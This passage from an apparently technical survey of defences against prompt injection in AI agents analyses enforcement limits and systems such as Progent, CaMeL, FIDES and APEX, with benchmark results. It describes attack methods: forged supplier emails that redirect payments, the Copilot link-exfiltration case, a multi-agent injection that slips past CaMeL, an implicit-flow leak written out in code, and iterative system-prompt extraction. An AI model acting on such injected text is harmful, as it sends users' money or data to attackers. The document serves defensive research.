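Safety properties can also depend on what happened earlier. The limit of 1,000 dollars on each payment would not stop an attacker from obtaining ten payments of 900 dollars to an account that had got onto the list. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant with a daily cap on the total it may transfer to any one recipient. The check keeps a running total for each recipient and refuses any transfer that would exceed the cap. Gu and Zhu treat approvals in a similar way. Each approval adds a mark to a store, each software release removes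 one, and a release cannot go ahead if the store is empty. Releases therefore never outnumber approvals, and nobody can use an approval twice.

The company also wants the assistant to report every bill it has paid. If the rule requires only that the report come eventually, it is not a safety property. However long the manager has waited, the next step could still be the report, so no finite trace can definitively break the rule. Such a rule, which requires something good to happen eventually, is a liveness property. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

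The company can often replace such a rule with a stricter one that is a safety property, such as forbidding a new payment while an earlier one remains unreported. A monitor that works by halting the assistant can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, a rule that each payment must be reported within an hour is a safety property, because nothing the assistant does later can undo a missed deadline. But the monitor could not enforce this rule by halting the assistant, because the hour would still run out.

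*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors can enforce more policies if they can hold back a program's actions and insert their own. For example, a monitor could keep a payment in a queue until the assistant has produced the report, then release both. Such monitors can enforce some liveness properties and some rules that are neither safety nor liveness properties.

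This extra power is harder to use when actions are irreversible and the check must decide before each one runs. Ray considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the check allows a payment, it cannot take the money back if the confirmation never arrives, but refusing the payment blocks some runs in which the confirmation would have come. Ray proves that, under these conditions, a check that never blocks an acceptable run can enforce only safety properties, even if it can substitute one action for another. A queue avoids this problem only if the assistant can continue and write its report before it has a receipt from the bank.

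### Rules that compare several runs

A third rule would address the central problem of prompt injection by forbidding the wording of a supplier's email from influencing which account receives money. However, a single trace may not show whether the assistant followed this rule.

Suppose two suppliers on the approved list have each sent a bill for 800 dollars, and the company has enough money to pay only one today. If the emails contain only the bills, the assistant pays the first supplier. If the second supplier's email also contains hidden text, the assistant pays the second supplier. Either payment goes to a listed account and stays below the limit. Only comparing the two runs would show that the hidden text changed the outcome, and the layer has just one of them.

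This rule is a form of noninterference, which was originally used to protect secrets by requiring that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states it as a condition on a whole system. For every trace the system can produce, it must also be able to produce one that contains no high-clearance inputs and looks the same to low-clearance users. To protect payments, one can replace the high-clearance inputs in this definition with the attacker's text, and what low-clearance users observe with the payments.

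Noninterference is therefore a property of a set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider call such a property a hyperproperty and define it as a set of sets of traces. It specifies which systems are acceptable, whereas an ordinary policy specifies which individual runs are acceptable. Letting a monitor hold back or insert actions does not solve the problem because, as Ligatti and colleagues note, the monitor still observes only one execution. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current agents and concludes that their guardrails cannot enforce rules about an action's purpose when those rules depend on comparing runs.

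A language model can also give different outputs for the same prompt. Because two runs may differ by chance, a fair comparison has to be between probabilities. *PACE* (2026), a defence that works at the tool boundary, uses this probabilistic form of noninterference as a yardstick but does not claim to achieve it.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter safety property that guarantees what noninterference was meant to secure. Schneider's best-known example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor then blocks even harmless messages. The equivalent rule for the accounts assistant would ban payments after it has read any supplier's email, which would leave it unable to pay bills. Systems that record where data came from are meant to allow a less drastic rule.

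### When the check lacks the facts

Attack B shows a different limit. "Pay only for work that the supplier has done" is a safety property, and paying 800 dollars for work never done violates it at a definite point. But the tool call contains an account and an amount, and neither shows whether anyone did the work. The layer can enforce the rule only if it gets that information from another source, such as a delivery record that the attacker cannot edit.

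Ray separates facts that a check can establish reliably, such as the total paid today, from those that need judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. A classifier can supply the judgement, but it will sometimes block a proper action or miss a bad one. Making it stricter means it misses fewer bad actions but blocks more proper ones. Ray shows that any given body of information has a best possible trade-off between these errors, which no combination of classifiers using the same information can improve. Better information can improve it. For Attack B, a reliable delivery record would probably help the company more than another model reading the same invoice.

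### Letting a model write the rules

The accounts assistant needs only a few rules, but more general agents need many. *Tether* (2026) describes a test environment whose policy has 24 rules, plus many lists of permitted items and exceptions for particular file paths. Seven of the rules exist only to protect secret data. A policy of this size can easily contain a gap, so Tether uses a language model to look for a proof that the policy has a desired property, or a sequence of actions that violates that property. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the result and rejects any faulty proof from the model. People still have to choose the right property to prove.

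Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, goes further and has a language model write the policy for each task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on that tool's inputs, and the system blocks any call that no rule permits.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy-writing model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up the Slack account and send a Slack message. After the agent looks up the account, the model restricts Slack messages to those addressed to "alice". One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to forward it, but Progent blocks the call because no rule in the policy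 permits sending email. The agent then posts the summary.

The injection could also mislead the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore passes every proposed change to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks whether the new policy permits anything that the old one did not. Progent automatically applies a change that only removes permissions, but one that adds permissions needs approval. If the injection leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the approver can still reject it.

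This guarantee depends on the approver making good decisions. Deployers can refuse all additions automatically, but the agent then couldn't complete Alice's list. Approving them all automatically would remove the protection. The third option is to have a human review them. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of changes needed approval, few enough for a person to examine with some care. But the request to read emails and the request to forward them both come from text that somebody sent to the user, so the approver has to judge which of them serves the task.

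Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material that contains injections. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents remained about as useful as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These attacks were static and did not take Progent into account. In separate tests, attacks aimed at the model that writes Progent's policies succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

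### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which they used both as the agent and to write the policies. They combined the first eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo with all the injections for that part, and ran each combination three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, to try to get the policy-writing model to permit it.

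| Part of AgentDojo | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Task success, no defence | Task success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The clearest evidence for Progent comes from the banking tasks, where attack success fell by a factor of ten while the agent completed as many tasks as before. The Slack result is more ambiguous because the agent also completed fewer than half as many of its assigned tasks, and a policy that blocks many actions indiscriminately will block attacks too. On the workspace tasks, the agent ignored the injections even without a defence, so Progent had no attacks to prevent, but task success still fell by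 half.

The workspace zeros also lower the average attack rates. Without them, the averages are about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent, and 4% under the adaptive attack, but the relative reduction is much the same.

Task success fell far more than in the original study, possibly because Shi and colleagues used the much larger GPT-4o to write policies. A small model may more often omit a permission the task needs. Progent also made about fifteen times as many model calls per task in the new test, because it had to generate the policy and revise it after tool calls.

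Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the rate fell from 4.2% to 2.6% because the reassuring language made the injected request less forceful, so the agent itself followed it less often. The fall is therefore not a sign that Progent does better against attackers who know about it. An attacker could try to write text that persuades the policy-writing model and is still forceful enough for the agent to follow. The experiment tested only one template. It did not include an automated search for better wording, of the kind that defeated StruQ and SecAlign, or attacks that use only tools the policy already permits, as Attack B does.

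The three runs gave similar results, which shows that the outcome is repeatable on the same tasks but is little evidence about other tasks or models. A stronger agent might resist more injections, or it might carry out complicated ones that Qwen2.5-7B could not complete. The test does show that Progent's protection is not limited to the model its designers tested, and that one reasonable attempt to exploit its weakest component failed.

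More experiments of this kind would mostly measure how well models write policies and how well approvers judge additions to them. Checking a call against a finished rule is deterministic, so an attacker cannot change the result with better wording. The accounts assistant does the same job every day, so the company can write its payment rules by hand. The adaptive attack would then have no policy-writing model to persuade, and an attacker who wanted to send money to a new account would first have to get that account onto the approved list.

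## Tracking where data came from

An attacker can try to get an account added to the approved list. Suppose the company lets the accounts assistant update the list when a supplier emails to say it has changed banks. A thief who forges such an email can redirect the supplier's next payment. The payment check will pass because the thief's account will already be on the list, and the check has no information about who supplied the account number.

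Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and how much the company trusts that source. Software that keeps this record can enforce rules such as "never send money to an account number that came from an email".

### Biba's integrity rules

In 1977 Kenneth Biba published a model for protecting data from improper changes. It assigns an integrity level to every piece of data and every subject (a user or running program). Narisetty and colleagues apply its two rules to agents: a subject that reads data below its level drops to the level of that data, and a subject may not write to anything above its level.

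Two levels, trusted and untrusted, are enough to handle the forged email. The assistant starts as trusted because its prompt contains only the company's instructions and the manager's request. When it opens the email, which anyone could have written, it drops to untrusted. It then proposes to pay the new account or add its number to the list. The payment tool and the list both belong to the trusted level, so the software refuses either action.

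The software refuses whether or not the model detects the forgery. It would also refuse if an honest supplier had changed banks. In that case, someone the company trusts has to endorse the new account number, which means explicitly allowing an action to depend on untrusted data. The manager could phone the supplier on a number already on file and then mark the new account as trusted. Endorsement changes the label but not the data, so it is only as reliable as the manager's check.

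The general technique is information-flow control. Software attaches labels to data, combines the labels whenever it combines the data, and checks them before an action. The simplest version for an agent keeps one label for the whole conversation, so a single email can block every later payment. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft tested such an agent on the AgentDojo benchmark. It completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% when nothing enforced the rules.

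### One model plans and another reads

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023 as a way around this problem. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them, storing the quarantined model's output in a variable and giving the privileged model only the variable's name.

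Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that must summarise three emails and send the summary to the user on Slack. The privileged model requests the emails, and the software puts them in a variable. The privileged model then calls the quarantined model to summarise the contents, and the software puts the summary in a second variable, which the privileged model sends to the user. A hostile email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a step that forwards the mailbox to a stranger, because the model that chooses the steps never reads the email.

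The pattern does not protect a payment that is already in the plan. If the plan is to find the account number in the email and pay it, the attacker can redirect the payment by supplying the number, without adding a step. The software must therefore also track where each value came from.

### CaMeL's interpreter

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with tracking of this kind. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a Python program before the agent reads anything untrusted. For a supplier's bill, the program might look like this in simplified form:

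```
email   = read_email("latest bill")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches a tag to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tag records the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the call, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. In Attack A, the quarantined model may well return the thief's account number on the second line. The interpreter tags the number as coming from the email, and a policy that requires a trusted source for account numbers denies the payment on the last line.

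CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they grant no permission. A tag only describes a value, and the policy determines from that description how the value may be used.

Untrusted data can still influence which parts of the program run. If the plan is to pay overdue bills today and the rest on Friday, an email can affect which of the two happens, but it can't add a third option. The privileged model remains in the trusted computing base because a badly written plan could do harm, but hostile text can't reach it directly.

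Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. The undefended agent solved 84%. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The loss of seven percentage points is modest, but it is an average over many kinds of task. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed, so the loss may be much larger for an agent that makes payments.

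### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model choose its next step after each tool result, as an ordinary agent does. It hides a result in a variable only if the result would change the conversation's label. When a list of emails arrives, for example, the planner might see the dates but only variable names in place of the subjects and bodies.

Each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part. If the agent derives a value z from x and y, then:

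label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join, written ⊔, combines the restrictions of both labels. For integrity, joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can list the people who may read the data, and the join keeps only those on both lists. If the manager and the payroll clerk may read one file, and the manager and a supplier may read another, only the manager may read a summary of both.

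FIDES then applies two kinds of policy. One allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and any inputs that matter, are trusted. The other allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it. A policy can set different rules for different inputs to the same call, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

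Sometimes the planner has to know what an email says before it can choose a step. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner has the quarantined model answer only yes or no, and the software enforces that format. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model put the details into a variable for the calendar tool. A policy may allow this because a single yes or no can hardly carry an injected instruction. But an attacker can still make the answer wrong, and Attack B requires only changing the answer to "Has the manager approved this bill?"

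The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right tool calls or final answer depend on what earlier calls return.

| AgentDojo setting | No enforcement | One label for the conversation | FIDES | Tasks that depend on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
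| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, eight points more than the single-label agent but 34 points fewer than the agent without enforcement. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the single-label agent doubled to 16 points. The policies themselves caused other losses, such as on a banking task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

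In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies off, so hiding text from the planner prevented most attacks. The policies stopped the rest. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks with the policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was a real success.

This result tests enforcement more than labelling. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were certain to cover every attack. In real use, a deployer has to label data without knowing the attacks in advance.

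### Who attaches the first label

Narisetty and colleagues argue that these first labels belong to the trusted computing base, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to assign them. FIDES as deployed treats unlabelled data as trusted. The systems also trust whatever the user types, including any text pasted from a supplier's email.

Some labels can be based on technical evidence. For instance, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which would let the company distinguish a real supplier's mailbox from an imitation. But that would not help if a thief had taken over the real mailbox or if the supplier were dishonest.

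*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that even correct labels on a value disappear once the value enters a model's conversation, for example in a summary. A system can label everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, but it cannot trace which source each word came from.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a hidden instruction can reach a planning model when one agent passes text to another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies set, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly kept the records in a variable, but then put the summary into a plain-language request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the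 request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program.

A policy based on sources might not have caught this, because the outside address now appeared to come from a trusted user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting requests between agents into two channels, one for instructions and one for untrusted values, so that the values keep their labels. On their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Protecting each agent individually stopped nearly all of those attacks, but an attacker who knew about the gap would target it. The system completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

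### Information that escapes the labels

Labels follow data when a program copies or combines it. Information can also pass through a program's choices, which is known as an implicit flow. Garby and colleagues give an example in which a program emails an outsider if a customer's secret balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks the obvious version, because the decision to send the email depends directly on the balance. It does not block a roundabout version, which looks roughly like this:

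```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

When the balance is high, the third line sets "tmp" to false and CaMeL labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so "rich" keeps its original value and public label, and the last line sends the email. The leak occurs because CaMeL adds the secret label only when an assignment runs, and the assignment to "rich" was skipped.

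A side channel leaks information through a by-product of a system's operation, such as an error or a delay. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure and does not track labels. Seeing whether the policy blocked an attempt can therefore reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find a balance below a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

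An outsider cannot directly order CaMeL to run a program like the one above because the planning model reads only the user's request, so these leaks are probably harder to exploit than an unprotected payment. Still, Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels and described the system as vulnerable to them.

FIDES leaves implicit flows out of its guarantee because, Costa and colleagues argue, blocking them all would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that it satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. Endorsement is an explicit command in the language, so an auditor can find every place where a program uses it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as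 many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that a system with a proven guarantee need not be less useful than one without, though banking is only one of the benchmark's settings.

### When untrusted content has to decide

Better labels do not help when the user wants the email to determine what happens. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and the payee to the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the choice of action to the list. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on to-do tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two types.

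Classifiers do badly on such tasks because an injected item on a to-do list looks just like a real one. Attacks that Ma and colleagues adapted to a classifier called PIGuard succeeded on 54.2% of the to-do tasks but only 17.3% of the fully specified ones. Against Progent and two other systems that restrict actions, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on every kind of task, partly because these systems often let an agent only read when the user has not named an action. This blocks the injected item but may also block the real ones. CaMeL gave the best protection overall and lost the most usefulness on four of the five models tested.

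AgentDojo contains few tasks that would expose this drawback. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan as it goes. This is a stricter test than Costa and colleagues' category of tasks that depend on results. The paper's own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require such revision. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, and the success rate of a standard, non-adaptive attack.

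| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score here is weak evidence that its defense is useful, because it completed no tasks and an agent that did nothing would score the same. It failed every task because its program is written in advance and can't include steps that the agent discovers later. DRIFT also starts with a plan but uses a model to judge departures from it, and it still completed more than half of the tasks that the undefended agent could do. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 55% of the tasks, while attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time. This seems a better balance,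 although adaptive attacks nearly always beat the model in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, which made the test harder for these systems by removing the usual way of handling such steps. The results show what the defences can do without human help, and a deployer who has a person available to endorse data could expect better results.

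Often the agent needs only a fact from outside content. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to report from the authority to direct. A test server may tell a coding agent that a test has failed, but it has no authority to decide what happens to the files on the developer's computer. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the same distinction with a user who asks an agent to register for an app. The agent has to get a verification code from an email that also contains an instruction to forward private mail. The software derives temporary permissions from the user's request, which let the agent read mail but not send it. The agent gets the code and finishes the registration, and the software blocks the forwarding.

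A to-do list does direct the agent, so someone has to endorse either the list or each action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares these options for an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can carry out all ten. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten actions. The paper's agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and takes the policies into account when it plans, so that it asks the user only when it must. On AgentDojo, the systems it was compared with needed up to 1.9 times as many human decisions. When no human was available, Prudentia completed up to nine percentage points more tasks than FIDES.

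Fewer requests should reduce the temptation to approve without looking, but each approval then covers more. A user who endorses the email also endorses any hidden eleventh item. Kolluri and colleagues counted human decisions only in runs without attacks and assumed that the human would approve, so their figures measure how much work the user saves but not how often a user would endorse a hostile email.

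### Deciding in advance what the task endorses

*APEX* (October 2026) starts from what the user's task endorses instead of labelling data. It divides attacks into three groups by whether the task authorises the action and whether it endorses the information behind that action.

| What the task endorses | Example for the accounts assistant | How APEX responds |
|---|---|---|
| It does not authorise the action or its inputs | Paying an account that is not on the list | Refuses the action |
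| It authorises the action, but not the use of the information that shaped it | Paying one listed supplier before another because of hidden text | Can expose the influence with planted markers |
| It endorses both, yet the result is harmful | Paying a listed supplier's false bill | Leaves it to other rules |

Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the user's request into a contract that cannot change afterwards. If the manager asks the assistant to pay this week's bills, the contract might require the supplier and amount to come from a bill in the mailbox and the account to come from the approved list, and allow the assistant to pay that amount to that account.

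When the assistant proposes a payment, APEX works backwards through the contract and tries to reconstruct each input from its records of earlier tool calls. The thief's account number in Attack A is in the email but not on the list, so APEX cannot reconstruct it from the permitted source and refuses the payment. Scripts limit the possible values to those from permitted sources, but if several remain, a language model chooses between them. The trusted computing base therefore still includes a narrow judgement by a model.

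APEX uses the planted markers to catch influence that this reconstruction misses. It replaces some untrusted content that the task does not need with a random string that an attacker cannot guess. If the string later appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information that was never endorsed for the task, so APEX stops the action. APEX does not plant markers where they might disturb the real task, so it can miss some of this influence.

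APEX's designers compared it with 13 other defences on six benchmarks. With APEX, no attacks succeeded on five of the benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. Under attack on AgentDojo, the agent completed 80.3% of its tasks with APEX, 74.9% with CaMeL and 73.8% with no defence. On ASB, where the attacker also adds tools of their own, attacks succeeded 59.8% of the time with no defence and 13.8% with CaMeL. On a subset of ASB, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against CaMeL from 10.8% to 26.3%, while the rate against APEX stayed at zero.

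Some injections succeeded against CaMeL here, though none did in its original evaluation. The choice of policies may explain part of the difference. *SoK* (2026) notes that CaMeL's protection assumes these have been specified correctly. The ASB attacks are also particularly easy for APEX to block, because they mostly call for tools unrelated to the user's task, which the contract rules out immediately. Without the contract check, attacks succeeded 57.6% of the time, almost as often as with no defence, while removing the markers made no difference. The designers ran the same test on two other benchmarks, where removing either part let some attacks through.

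APEX cannot write a contract for "do everything in this email", because the permitted actions are unknown until the agent reads the email. Its designers suggest setting explicit limits on who may give instructions and which actions they may authorise, and requiring the user's approval for any change to those limits.

The protection also depends on how the user words the request. If the manager in Attack B asked the agent to pay the bills that suppliers have sent, the request authorizes both the payment and reliance on the invoice, so APEX has no grounds to refuse. If the manager asked it to pay the bills that the manager has approved, the contract can require the approval to come from the manager's own records, which don't contain the supplier's claim of approval.

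## When the harm is in the text itself

In Attack C, a supplier's email makes the accounts assistant falsely tell the manager that a dispute is settled. The manager believes this, stops preparing the company's claim, and misses the deadline. The payment check doesn't help because there is no payment to block, and the report goes to its usual recipient. Under FIDES, the report would be labeled untrusted because it draws on supplier emails, but so would every accurate report. A policy that blocked untrusted text here would therefore stop the assistant from reporting at all.

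CaMeL does not prevent this either, because the quarantined model that reads the email also writes the summary. The interpreter can ensure that the summary goes only to the manager, but not that it is accurate. CaMeL's designers explicitly list defense against such text-to-text attacks as a non-goal, according to Narisetty and colleagues, who expect this undefended channel to grow as agents write more of the text that people act on.

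### Four kinds of harmful text

Harmful text takes several forms, and a check would need different information to stop each of them.

Injected text can make an assistant mislead its reader with a false or slanted account. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice with text that makes an assistant report a total of 50 dollars when the invoice shows 500. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes a slanted recommendation, in which hidden text pushes a résumé to the top of a pile. To catch either one, a check would need the right answer to compare against.

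An attacker can use the agent's text to get the user to do what the agent cannot. For example, the email in Attack C could make the assistant advise the manager to confirm the settlement by phoning a number that the attacker answers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a real case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to a user's mail. A phishing email made Copilot search the mailbox, hide what it found in a link as invisible characters, and ask the user to click the link. Clicking it sent the data to the attacker. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

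A reply can also cause harm by disclosing a secret to someone who shouldn't see it, even if the text is true. Checking for this requires knowing both the secret and what the reader is allowed to see. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to assume that others may recover anything in a prompt, and to keep secrets out of it.

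Disallowed content, such as instructions for making a weapon, is harmful regardless of who reads it or whether it relates to the user's task. Users try to get it through jailbreaks, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that jailbreaking can also be the goal of a prompt injection, for example when a hostile web page makes an assistant produce abusive text. Checking for such content requires judging the text against the provider's rules, usually with a classifier.

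### How often attackers can distort a summary

Security teams use models to summarise logs of attempted break-ins. Attackers write part of those logs, because a log records the web address or user name that an intruder typed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested what happens when those entries contain injections. The test used gpt-4o-mini, which is small and old by current standards, and gave it no tools.

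The most effective text imitated the end of a log entry and added a statement that the entry was harmless. Without a defence, 96% of the summaries of malicious entries described the entry as harmless, left out the attack or played it down. The rate fell to 75% when the software put each field between tags and told the model to treat it as untrusted data. Also removing suspicious phrases lowered it to 27%. When the model was restricted to prewritten wording, without removing the phrases, the rate was 38%, because the model could still pick the wording for a harmless event.

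When the undefended model only had to label each entry, the same kind of text succeeded 17% of the time. A summary gives an attacker more to influence, since the model has to choose what to mention and how much weight to give it. Distorted summaries are also harder to detect. Almost none of those in the undefended test contained an explicit "benign" label, so a program searching for that label would have missed nearly all of them.

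Newer models resist crude attacks much better, but they remain vulnerable to some that stay close to the user's task. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo's workspace tasks in which a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had resisted every attack. They then had another model rewrite the attacks so that they concerned the subject of the user's request, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action or reply without adding an action.

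| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, original cases | Attacks that succeeded, rewritten cases | User tasks completed, rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 | not listed here |
| MELON | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 | not listed here |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| PromptArmor | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| CaMeL | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

MELON compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's request, and an injection that waits for a particular request may do nothing in the run without it. PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove injected text, gave the best balance here. CaMeL failed only once, but that is less impressive given that the agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks. With 40 cases, differences of one or two attacks mean little. The experiment changed three properties of the attacks at once, so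 it does not show how much each contributed, and some of the altered content was in tool calls.

Many attacks on content contain no command for a defence to detect. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built a benchmark at Amazon in which planted text interferes with the task already in progress. In 38 of its 90 cases, the harm lies in free text such as an email or a note. For each case, they wrote several attacks with the same harmful goal. Some were instructions to the agent, while others were false claims about the current situation or about what a figure meant.

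Across five models, a defence that removes suspected injections cut the success rate of commands from 15.0% to 2.4%, but that of false claims about the current situation only from 18.6% to 12.1%. These averages cover all 90 cases, including those where the harm is a wrong amount or recipient. Progent lowered the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the attacks mostly used tools that the task needed anyway. The models were older ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, so current models may do better. The gap between commands and claims is more useful than the absolute rates, since many defences look for commands.

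Zhang and colleagues therefore define planted text as an injection if it tries to settle a question that its source has no authority to settle. The supplier in Attack C can speak for itself, but it can't decide alone that a dispute with the company is over. If the manager had asked only for the supplier's view, a lie in the email would be misinformation, and detecting it would ordinarily take independent evidence. The distinction also suggests a partial remedy, which is to attribute claims to their sources. "The supplier says that the dispute is settled" would have been true, and the manager would probably have checked the claim.

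### Checking text before delivery

An execution-control layer can still act on text. Sending a report is an event, like sending a payment, and software outside the model can hold the report until a check has run. Chang and colleagues count an agent's final response as an action when they classify attacks, so they put an attack that changes only what the response says in the same category as one that changes only a tool call's inputs. "Never deliver a false report" is also a safety property in Schneider's sense. But the layer fails to stop Attack C because, as with Attack B, it lacks the facts, and nothing in the sentence "the dispute is settled" shows whether it is true.

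Software can enforce some rules about text using only facts it already has. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested one such rule. They put three secrets in a model's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second model played a user trying to extract them. It wrote ten attacks per round, received a score for each, and used the best ones and the replies to write the next ten. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with safety filters off.

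The researchers compared nine configurations. One was an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. The scoring program also looked for matching text, adding 0.3 to a reply's score for each secret, 0.1 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each long phrase from the prompt. The table shows when each defence first let through a reply that scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

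| Defence | Round of first near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input with fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's input | 84 |
| Ranked instructions | 247 |
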